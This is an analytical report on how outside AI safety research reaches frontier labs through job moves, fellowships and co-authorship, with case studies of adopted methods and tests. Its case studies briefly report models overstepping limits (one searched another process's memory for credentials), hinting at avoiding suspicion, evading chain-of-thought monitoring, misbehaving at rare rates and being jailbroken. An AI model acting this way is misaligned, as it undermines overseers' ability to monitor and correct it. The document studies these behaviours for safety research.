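Former lab staff started some of the best-known outside groups. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Transformer reported in December 2025 that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, now runs the Alignment Research Center. Christiano went on to become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

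People who make this move take knowledge of the lab with them and leave behind colleagues who know their work. Those colleagues may read a METR report because they once worked with one of its authors. Fellowships create similar ties for people who have never worked at a lab.

Safety researchers also cluster in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, co-workers or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. This is a journalist's impression, but it suggests many people in the area could get a paper to a lab by asking someone they know.

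### Inventors who change jobs

Economists have used patents to follow inventors from one employer to another, but nobody has published a comparable study of safety researchers. The economists count citations between patents, an imperfect measure partly because patent examiners add many of the citations.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied how citations to an inventor's earlier patents change when a new firm hires them. Firms tend to hire people whose work they already find useful, and the hiring firms in the study were citing their future recruits' patents unusually often even before the move. To account for this, Singh and Agrawal paired each of the recruits' patents with a similar one by another inventor and compared how citations to the two changed after the move.

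An earlier version of *Recruiting for Ideas* estimated that hiring someone increased the firm's use of that person's earlier patents by about 202%, or roughly threefold. The journal version (2011) gives 219%. Citations rose from a low base, from 1.4 a year for every 100 earlier patents to about 4.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits who built on their own ideas. Inventors who did not work with the recruit accounted for only a third, and the recruit's share remained large over time. A lab that hires an outside researcher may therefore use that person's earlier work much more without many of its other staff using it. If the recruit leaves or changes projects, the lab could lose much of the benefit.

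The kind of recruit also affects how much an employer learns. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) examined engineers who moved from American firms to firms in other countries. The engineers were more likely to bring knowledge with them when their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, and when they worked outside its core areas. By analogy, a lab with a large interpretability team might learn less from hiring another interpretability researcher than from hiring its first expert in a neglected subject.

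Former lab staff at METR or the Alignment Research Center have moved the other way, so the more relevant question is whether their former colleagues pay attention to their new work. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) found that about 50% more knowledge flowed back to the place an inventor had left than if the inventor had never lived there. Much of this went through people who had worked at the same institution and stayed in touch. The effect was nearly twice as large between fields as within them, perhaps because people in the same field already have other ways to hear about each other's work.

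Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, studied the same question in companies, using 154 semiconductor firms and about 42,000 patents. They controlled for alliances between firms, similar technology and hiring in the opposite direction. When a firm lost an inventor to a company in another region, it cited that company's patents about 25% more over the following years. They found no significant change when the inventor went to a nearby company.

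They suggest two explanations for the 25%. The inventor may keep talking to old colleagues, or the old colleagues may start to watch the new employer because someone they respect has gone there. The second effect doesn't require any private conversation, and it would help a small, unfamiliar organisation most, since a respected recruit makes its work look more credible. A new safety group that hires someone from OpenAI might gain readers at OpenAI, including for papers the recruit didn't write.

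The result for nearby firms is probably the most useful one for AI safety. Corredoira and Rosenkopf think that one more contact adds little where people already have many ways to hear about each other's work. A former lab employee may therefore bring few extra readers to a group in Berkeley, but could make much more difference to a group in a city with no frontier lab.

The 25% figure may partly reflect converging research interests, which could lead firms both to exchange staff and to cite each other more. To check for this, Corredoira and Rosenkopf also ran three statistical models that compared each pair of firms with itself over time. An effect remained in two of the three. Semiconductor firms in the 1980s and 1990s also had strong reasons to guard their knowledge, while outside safety researchers mostly want labs to use theirs. Having a person carry the knowledge might therefore matter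 less in AI safety, although the evidence from mathematics, where authors also publish openly, suggests that it would still matter.

### Closeness and independence

Close ties can make outside researchers less willing to criticise a lab. An evaluator who finds a serious problem with a model may have friends on the team that built it, or hope to work there. People Transformer interviewed generally thought that researchers handled these tensions in good faith, but the ties still create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Funding is another connection. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

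People who know each other may also come to share the same mistakes. Transformer quotes a paper's warning that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme, and that groupthink is a constant risk. Word of mouth could make this worse. A lab researcher who hears about a result from three friends may count this as three separate endorsements, even if all three friends saw it in the same chat group.

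Ties to labs can also pull attention away from other research. Some academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream academic venues and rediscovered existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. If he is right, close contact brought outside research closer to one company's preferences without making it more useful for safety.

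Keeping a distance from labs also has drawbacks. Outsiders who never talk to lab staff have to guess which problems matter, and some will guess wrong. This is a good argument for close ties when researchers are developing a training method or a monitor, because a lab has to be able to use what they make and can test it for itself. The argument is weaker for researchers who evaluate a lab's models, since the public needs to trust their findings even when the lab dislikes them. Evaluators still need to know how a model works, but they could get that knowledge through a contract setting out what the lab must show them and what they may publish.

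*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes formal arrangements of this kind, including confidential third-party audits and better model access for outside researchers under non-disclosure agreements. One formal channel already exists through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with those dangers, so outsiders who want to know which safeguards a lab has tried may still have to ask someone they know personally.

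## Fellowships as a route into labs

A researcher who has never worked at a lab and knows nobody there can still apply for a fellowship, which pays for some months of research under a mentor who often works at a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), an independent nonprofit, pairs fellows with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits and government bodies.

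### From application to paper

MATS applicants first choose broad research tracks. Those who advance apply to streams, each with one or more mentors and a research agenda, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the application data. A language model screened and scored the applications, roughly 600 people reached the final stage, and mentors ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that an earlier programme accepted about 4 to 5% of all applicants, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship in London, accepts about 3%. Anthropic gives no rate on its programme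 page, though Kidd recalled a figure of around 2%.

Personal ties may already help when people apply to fellowships. Applicants to MATS could name up to two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. The second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom probably left the process early. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, still less than half the rate for the first group. Referees at these organisations may simply know stronger candidates, and the references added only modestly to what the rest of an application showed.

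The project often comes from the mentor. In MATS's Anthropic stream, staff pitch ideas in the first week, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they submit their preferences. The staff member who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about milestones. Fellows can pitch ideas too. Other streams range from one on scheming, where mentors set the direction, to one on biosecurity, where fellows have wide latitude to define their own project.

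MATS fellows work full-time and usually see their mentor for at least an hour a week, with messages in between. For its winter 2027 programme, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. About three-quarters of fellows stay for a further 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who stays partly through a double-blind review of their work and partly on the mentor's endorsement, so knowing the mentor well still matters.

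Fellows in the Anthropic stream usually finish with a paper on which they are first or joint first author. Some then get jobs at labs, and a mentor's reference can help them do so. Kidd said that candidates need references from people employers trust, and that it is very hard to get ahead without them.

### A reader before publication

A lab mentor knows about a fellow's result before anyone has written it up. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a lab researcher has a 10% chance of noticing a stranger's paper, a 20% chance of opening it if they notice it, a 50% chance of believing it if they open it, and a 10% chance of using it if they believe it:

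Stranger's paper: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If the same research comes from the researcher's own fellow, the first two steps are certain:

Fellow's paper: 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 1 in 20

The research is no better, but this reader is 50 times as likely to use it. The last two factors may also rise. A mentor has seen which experiments failed and so has good reason to trust the final result. The mentor also probably pitched the question because the lab wanted an answer. But mentors may judge a result too generously when they helped produce it.

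The mentor still has to persuade the people who train or monitor the lab's models, and they may never have heard of the project. Mentors can also leave the lab. OpenAI planned to notify its first fellows by 25 July 2026, the month its head of safety left.

Fellows don't necessarily gain access to a lab's private systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, according to a company job posting. If lab staff doubt outside results because they come from weaker models, they may doubt fellows' results for the same reason.

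Most fellows probably have no lab mentor. A review by Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, far more than the lab programmes and MATS can take. Fellowships without lab mentors can still teach people how to reach labs. One 2025 fellow of ERA, a programme in Cambridge, worked on a project called Deep Ignorance. The fellow says in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* that they focused on getting people at frontier companies to see the work because of advice from staff, speakers and other fellows.

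### Lab co-authors on conference papers

The dataset of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS also records which organisation led each paper. Its creators searched the full text of about 2,300 papers for the names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. They found a connection to at least one of these in about 600 papers.

MATS led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. The order changes when the count includes every paper with an author from the organisation:

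| Lab | Papers with a lab author | Papers led by the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 42 |
| OpenAI | 74 | 42 at most |
| Anthropic | 51 | 42 at most |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top three, which sets their upper limits. Other organisations therefore led 65 of Google DeepMind's papers, at least 32 of OpenAI's and at least 9 of Anthropic's. At least one lab author on each of these papers presumably knew the result before it came out.

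The counting rules favour MATS. A fellowship programme counts as a paper's host even if the authors mention it only in their acknowledgements, while a company counts as the leader only if its own authors led the work. The search could also miss a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. The published totals don't show how many of MATS's 48 papers had a lab co-author. Some lab co-authors on other papers may have been interns or university collaborators who had changed jobs.

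MATS, the leading host, accounts for only about 2% of the safety papers. Together, the tracked organisations and funders were connected to 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but to only 150 of the 954 that the creators could retrieve for 2026. Fellowships are producing more papers, but researchers outside this network account for most of the growth.

### Where fellows end up

Anthropic's programme began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who were not Anthropic employees. It now lasts four months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on safety. That could be around 70 people, or fewer if the 200 includes current fellows.

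An earlier version of the programme page gave higher figures for the first cohort. Over 80% of those fellows produced papers and more than 40% joined Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial copy of the page. The difference doesn't necessarily mean the programme has become less effective. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, 40% would be only four to six fellows. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and a paper can be produced without being published.

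By 2026 MATS had supported over 500 researchers. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security, according to MATS, and 10% have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The 80% includes people working outside frontier labs. Kidd explained that a similar figure included independent researchers living on grants.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many MATS alumni work at labs. A breakdown of a 2025 MATS alumni survey lists all 18 respondents from one cohort at frontier labs and 94% of them at AI safety organisations, so the categories either overlap or contain errors. According to the Anthropic stream's description, its fellows often end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, but it gives no figure. Alumni at labs don't always do safety research. In an earlier MATS survey, two alumni described their work as pretraining at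 Anthropic, though one of them also worked on alignment.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support, an OpenAI mentor and the option of a desk in Berkeley alongside other fellows. They also receive credits for OpenAI's public interface, but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The first cohort is still at work, so it is too early to know how many will publish or join the company.

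Google DeepMind does not appear to run a comparable safety fellowship, but its staff mentor fellows through MATS. Victoria Krakovna, for example, mentors in a London stream that offers projects such as building test environments for models that sabotage decisions. In June, Google DeepMind and several other funders offered up to $10 million for outside research on the safety of interacting AI systems (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). That money pays for research grants, which don't by themselves give a researcher a mentor at the lab.

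### Selection or training

The high placement rates don't show how much difference a fellowship makes, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 20 would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

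One of the better sources is the earlier MATS survey, which 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who thought the paper might have happened anyway with people who thought it probably would not have. Successful alumni may also have been more willing to reply. 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, which Thomas-Walters takes as a sign that many would have entered the field regardless.

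The surveys are more useful for showing what fellows think they gained. In the first survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Alumni seem to value the contacts and credentials about as much as the training.

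Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who just got in with people who just missed out. Programmes already score their applicants, and two people on either side of the cut-off should be about equally able:

Effect of the fellowship = average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

The outcome could be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which a researcher can usually check online without a survey. Selection seems noisy enough to make comparing applicants close to the cut-off workable. In three MATS cohorts, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These figures probably understate how well MATS can tell applicants apart, because mentors rate only admitted applicants, who are more alike than the whole pool, but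 this matters little for comparisons near the cut-off.

Most single cohorts are too small to reliably compare applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second were working in safety 18 months later. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would need about 385 in each. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, so it would have to combine several cohorts or pool its data with other programmes.

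Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers more than 600 fellows from nine programmes, over 10% of whom did another fellowship afterwards. If applicants MATS narrowly rejects often go to Pivotal, comparing them with MATS fellows would measure the advantage of MATS over Pivotal, which could be small even if both programmes help a great deal.

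Kidd objects that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, and that the realistic alternative for many fellows is to move to a research hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails". Measuring how long people take to find their first safety job would test this. Someone who helps run a similar programme also objects that a few exceptional participants produce most of the benefit, while this method measures the effect on borderline ones. Thomas-Walters replies that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and this comparison can't settle the disagreement because exceptional applicants rarely get rejected.

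None of these outcomes would show whether labs read a fellow's work more because of the fellowship. A better test would take papers that fellows wrote afterwards without their mentors, and check which labs cite them. If training made the work better, every lab should cite it more. If the personal tie matters, the mentor's lab should cite it more than other labs do. Near misses could provide the baseline, using the lab of the mentor they had hoped to work with:

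Effect of the tie = (citation rate at the mentor's lab − rate at other labs, for fellows) − (the same difference for near misses)

The test should exclude citations by the mentor, who already knows the fellow. It would still miss uses of the research that a lab never publishes, but it requires only application records and public papers.

Selection alone can also affect whose work gets read. Several commenters on Thomas-Walters' audit pointed out that programmes save employers time by screening candidates. Lab researchers may likewise treat a fellowship as a sign that an unfamiliar author is worth reading. An applicant who narrowly missed selection would not have that advantage, even if their work was equally good.

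### Openness and influence over research topics

Fellowships are formally much more open than most academic routes. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers. OpenAI says it puts research ability ahead of credentials, but it requires references. Kidd said that the median age of MATS fellows is 27, and that about 20% have no bachelor's degree and about 15% have a doctorate.

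Kidd advised applicants to produce a piece of research and get a strong reference from someone important, but the reference is hard to get without contacts. Neel Nanda's stream instead asks applicants to spend ten hours on an interpretability problem and present what they find. An unknown applicant can do well at this if they have the time.

Researchers who gain a reader inside a lab through a fellowship often give up some control over their research question. Anthropic's staff propose the projects for its fellows, who work on topics that fit the company's research priorities. In comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one reader worried that the programme's mentors and selection process might produce fellows who disproportionately wanted to join labs. People who hope for a job at a company have a reason to choose projects it will like, even if nobody tells them to.

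Any junior researcher depends on a supervisor's interests, and labs can usefully support topics that get little space at academic conferences. Anthropic's fellowship topics include AI control, model organisms and model welfare, on which the three big conferences have accepted very few papers. A fellow at Anthropic may therefore find it easier to work on these topics than a doctoral student who needs conference papers.

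Lab mentors' influence over what fellows study is more worrying for research that a lab has reason to avoid, such as a study that might show its safeguards are inadequate. A lab mentor could still propose such a study, but outside researchers shouldn't have to wait for that. MATS can offer an alternative because many of its mentors work at nonprofits. A fellow who studies a lab's weaknesses under one of these mentors keeps more independence but has to find another way to get the lab to read the result.

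## Outside results that labs used, traced to their route

Labs sometimes name the outside work they use in a system card, a research paper or a recruitment page. The authors and dates then show part of how the work reached the lab. Most outside research leaves no such record, so the cases here are not a random sample.

### Activation oracles

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes these numbers as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues described the method in *Activation Oracles*, a preprint posted on 17 December 2025.

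The oracle reads a question that contains placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the model they are studying to the oracle's own:

New activation = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × (*v* ÷ ‖*v*‖)

Here *h* is the oracle's activation, *v* is the activation from the model under study, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so the oracle can take activations from different sources without a separate adjustment for each.

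In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model hinted at but never said. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, it had to find hidden instructions that a model was following, and scored 59% against 52%. Simple prompting tricks beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests. But the oracle is easy to try, since training one for a small open model took about 10 hours on a single high-end GPU.

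Adam Karvonen, the first author, was at MATS and the nonprofit Truthful AI. Four of the 11 authors worked at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, who co-supervised the project with Owain Evans of Truthful AI. The team also trained an oracle on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model whose activations outsiders cannot normally obtain. Some Anthropic staff therefore knew the result before it appeared on arXiv, because they had helped produce it.

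Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, 111 days after the preprint. It describes an activation verbalizer, a tool that summarises individual activations in words. Anthropic had already used the tool for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, where it was called an "activation oracle". Anthropic changed the name because its version is trained without the labelled questions and answers that Karvonen and colleagues used. It had therefore adopted the general idea but not the published training method. Four Anthropic staff worked on the paper, so ideas may have passed both ways between Anthropic and its outside collaborators.

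The verbalizer contributed to the safety assessment. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code, so it searched another program's memory for them. The verbalizer's output for this was "attempting to extract secrets from an active Python process's memory". In another episode, someone had leaked the answers to a test to the model. According to the forum post *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, the verbalizer's output mentioned avoiding suspicion, although nothing like that appeared in the model's written reasoning. The verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to concepts that recur at different points in the text.

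According to the post, this history should encourage outsiders, since a technique can reach the most advanced models within weeks of publication. But the lab had co-authors on the research, so it knew about the technique well before publication. The post's other example, emotion vectors (directions in a model's activations that correspond to emotions), is even weaker because it comes from Anthropic's own research. The post dates that paper to 9 April, two days after the system card that used it.

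Karvonen and colleagues built directly on LatentQA, which Alexander Pan and two colleagues at Berkeley had introduced a year earlier. Anthropic's description of its tool cites the later preprint but not the Berkeley one. The later team's contacts at Anthropic may not explain this, because the team also trained on much more varied data and showed that the method worked on tasks unlike those in its training. Both would have made the work more attractive to a lab, whoever had written it.

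Outsiders were still finding problems after Anthropic had adopted the idea. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a preprint from June, shows that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that, without reading anything deeper. It also finds faults in the standard training data. A lab that can check a tool against its other methods doesn't need to wait for answers to such questions, and peer review probably wouldn't have settled them by April.

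### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues posted a preprint on what they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should rule over people. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training data explained that they needed the insecure code for a class.

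None of the authors worked at a frontier lab, but OpenAI published its own study of the effect in June, four months after the paper came out, and identified features inside the model that controlled it. OpenAI's researchers had therefore noticed the result, found it credible enough to test and written up their own experiments before the original paper was due to appear at the ICML conference in July.

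A model learns from the insecure-code examples partly by inferring what kind of assistant would behave that way. In inoculation prompting, developers therefore add a training instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model has less reason to treat it as part of its general character. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. The version of the experiment with the class had already suggested that this could work.

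Two preprints developed inoculation prompting in October 2025. Daniel Tan, who had co-written the emergent misalignment paper, led one of them, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote the other. In November, Anthropic reported that it was using the technique to train Claude. The lab had changed how it trained its models about nine months after emergent misalignment was discovered and about one month after the preprints.

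Anthropic also uses the original finding to interpret what happens in training. In one episode during Mythos Preview's training, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature associated with guilt became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding something the model represented as wrong could encourage other bad behaviour, and named emergent misalignment as a way this might happen.

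This is the strongest case here of work without a lab co-author changing what labs do, but the work did have ties to labs. Evans mentors fellows and works with lab staff, and many people from these projects later collaborated with labs or joined them, according to *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*. He is also known mainly within a fairly small circle. One commenter on the post had never heard his name.

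The post puts more weight on the kind of result. It argues that Evans's group found problems labs could not ignore, and that the labs then committed their own resources to them. Evans wants findings that can be stated in a sentence or two with few caveats. Emergent misalignment meets that standard, and it concerned a model OpenAI was selling. A stranger with the same finding might also have received a quick reply. A single case is not enough to check this, but the possibility is a reason not to attribute the response entirely to the contacts.

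### A defence against new jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A lab cannot anticipate every jailbreak, so it needs a way to react to new ones. In November 2024, the preprint *Rapid Response* proposed taking a few examples of a new attack, having a language model generate many variations on them, and training a filter to block the whole family. With one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15.

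Anthropic attributes the method to one of its fellows and calls it a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards. ASL-3 is Anthropic's level of protection for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied these safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, about six months after the preprint. Two of the five authors, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, worked at Anthropic.

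The method, or at least the approach, has lasted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists rapid-response options for jailbreaks among the protections against weapons misuse.

Of the cases with a clear record, this one has the closest tie to the lab and the most practical use, and the two are probably connected. A team that wants to defend its own product can choose a project to suit its systems. An outsider with an equally good filter would have to persuade the safeguards team to replace or extend something it already understood. However, the only source for how important the method was is a page advertising Anthropic's fellowship, where the company has good reason to mention this result and not an equally useful one from elsewhere.

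### Tests that arrived without a lab co-author

The most promising counterexample is a test of whether a model can deliberately misbehave at a very low rate. A model that did something harmful once in 100,000 conversations would probably pass a test of 1,000 conversations, yet could cause harm many times a day once millions of people used it. In a March 2026 preprint, Serrano and colleagues measured this ability by asking a model to take a harmless action at a set rate, such as giving a variable a particular name 1% of the time.

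Anthropic reported its own version of the test on 7 April, at most five and a half weeks later. It ran each model 4,000 times in each of five settings, two of which it had added itself. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have taken the action about 40 times in each setting. The results were well below that:

| Source of randomness | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
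| Random identifier in the prompt | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Suggested method for generating randomness | 14 | 22 | 18 |
| Each of the other three settings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic checked the outside finding as well as borrowing the test, and its results for Opus 4.5 roughly matched those in the preprint. The test was still in use in September, when the Mythos 5.1 card included a section on it.

Anthropic does not explain how it found the preprint or whether any of its staff knew the authors. If none did, this would be the fastest recorded case of a lab picking up work from strangers, and would show that an unsolicited preprint can reach a lab's release process in weeks. But if the authors had talked to Anthropic before publication, that would explain the speed just as well.

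MASK is a clearer case of a test without an Anthropic co-author. It measures whether a model will lie under pressure. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released it as a preprint in March 2025. Anthropic used it in the April 2026 card, at most 13 months later, and again in September. But the Center for AI Safety is well known, and the September card also includes a virology test that the center created with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

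Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at New York University posted the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, in October 2021, and a computational linguistics conference published it the following year. BBQ asks a model questions about people from different social groups and measures how often the model falls back on stereotypes. Anthropic reported BBQ results for Claude 2 in July 2023 and still runs the benchmark. Bowman was already working at Anthropic when it reported those results, while Parrish went to Google.

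When a lab uses a researcher's result, any tie between them may have formed after the result came out. Labs hire people who do useful work, and a widely used benchmark is a good reason to hire its authors. Someone who looked only at current affiliations would conclude that personal connections led labs to use BBQ, when BBQ may have led to those connections.

Direct preference optimization shows that methods can also reach labs from universities. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in May 2023. It trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without first training a separate model to score them. NeurIPS accepted the paper that year, and in December 2024 OpenAI began offering the method to customers for adapting its models. Eric Mitchell, one of the lead authors, later worked at OpenAI. This is only a partial counterexample, because the customer product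 doesn't show whether OpenAI trains its own models this way, and the method is a general one that safety researchers happen to find useful.

Apart from this method, the results with the weakest ties are all tests. This makes sense because a lab can run an outside test without changing its model, and it can use a well-known benchmark to compare itself with competitors. A new monitor or training method has to fit the lab's own systems, which outsiders can't see. An author with no contacts may therefore find it easier to get a lab to run a test than to get it to adopt a safeguard.

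Labs arrange some outside tests directly, so no one has to discover them in a paper. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests of biological design, and Dyno graded some of the results. METR examined the same model's ability to do AI research. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicate that METR also contributed to the next card in November. Such arrangements can end when a test stops being informative. Anthropic plans to drop SecureBio's test of whether models can get dangerous DNA past screening, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

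### What the labs cite

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ends with a list of 13 references. Anthropic's cards cite research through links and footnotes instead, so for Anthropic the count below covers only two passages of the Mythos Preview card, one on the recurring tools for examining the model's internals and one on the test of rare actions. Both describe methods from the research literature, so they probably cite outside work more heavily than the card as a whole.

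The counting rule assigns each work to its first author's employer and treats fellows as outsiders. It separates safety research from general capability tests and excludes links to other system cards and Wikipedia. The venue is wherever the lab's reference or link leads.

| | OpenAI, full list | Anthropic, two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Research works and web pages cited | 13 | 4 |
| Led by the lab itself | 6 | 1 |
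| Outside tests of capability | 5 | 0 |
| Outside safety research | 2 | 3 |
| Outside safety research on arXiv | 1 | 3 |
| Outside safety research in conference proceedings or on a forum | 0 | 0 |
| Outside safety research with a co-author at the lab | 2 | at least 2 |

Both outside safety papers in OpenAI's list are about chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, led a position paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. Researchers from several labs, including OpenAI, co-wrote it. The second paper, for which OpenAI gives no link, tests how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker of OpenAI is a co-author.

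These papers relate to one of the card's main findings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to write anything incriminating there, which makes it harder to monitor. Two references are very few, but they concern a problem OpenAI takes seriously, and its staff helped write both papers.

The five capability tests, by contrast, come mostly from universities and nonprofits, including New York University, Berkeley and the research organisation FutureHouse. One of them is the only reference in the list that links to conference proceedings, those of ICML 2025. This contrast fits the individual cases, where tests spread further without help than methods did.

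The three outside safety works that Anthropic used are preprints on activation oracles, rare actions and persona vectors. Persona vectors are a way of finding personality traits in a model's activations. Anthropic calls the persona vectors paper "our prior work", but fellows led it, with Evans and an Anthropic researcher among the other authors. If fellows counted as Anthropic staff, the number of outside safety works would fall from three to two.

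A reference list can also miss outside work that a lab used. OpenAI tested Astra in an arena run by the security company Gray Swan and on problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, but OpenAI's reference list includes neither. The bias this creates is hard to guess, since a lab might as easily omit a friend's benchmark as a stranger's.

### Preprints, conferences and forums compared

The table lists the six main cases. Each delay runs from the first public version to the first use listed here, so some of the true delays may be shorter.

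| Result | First appeared | Ties to the lab | Documented use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracles | Preprint, December 2025 | Four Anthropic co-authors | Examining Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Emergent misalignment | Preprint, February 2025 | No lab co-author, but many contacts | OpenAI study, June 2025; remedy in Claude's training, November 2025 | 4 and 9 months |
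| Rapid response | Preprint, November 2024 | Fellow with Anthropic co-authors | Claude's safeguards, May 2025 | 6 months |
| Rare actions | Preprint, March 2026 | Not known | Testing Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Under 6 weeks |
| MASK | Preprint, March 2025 | No Anthropic co-author | Testing Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At most 13 months |
| BBQ | Preprint, October 2021 | Senior author joined Anthropic later | Testing Claude 2, July 2023 | 21 months |

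All six results first appeared as preprints. This is only weak evidence that lab staff found them on arXiv, because most machine learning papers are posted there whether or not a conference accepts them. Even if lab staff read only conference programmes, nearly all the results they used would still have arXiv versions.

In three of these cases, the lab staff who used the results can't have been waiting for a conference to present them. Anthropic took about as long to use activation oracles in a published safety assessment as NeurIPS takes to decide on a submission. OpenAI published its work on emergent misalignment before the original paper reached its conference. The test of rare actions was in use after a few weeks. Of the cases here, only BBQ and direct preference optimization were clearly published at a conference before labs used them, and they had the longest delays. Both also date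 from a time when labs released models less often, so the venue may have had little to do with the delays.

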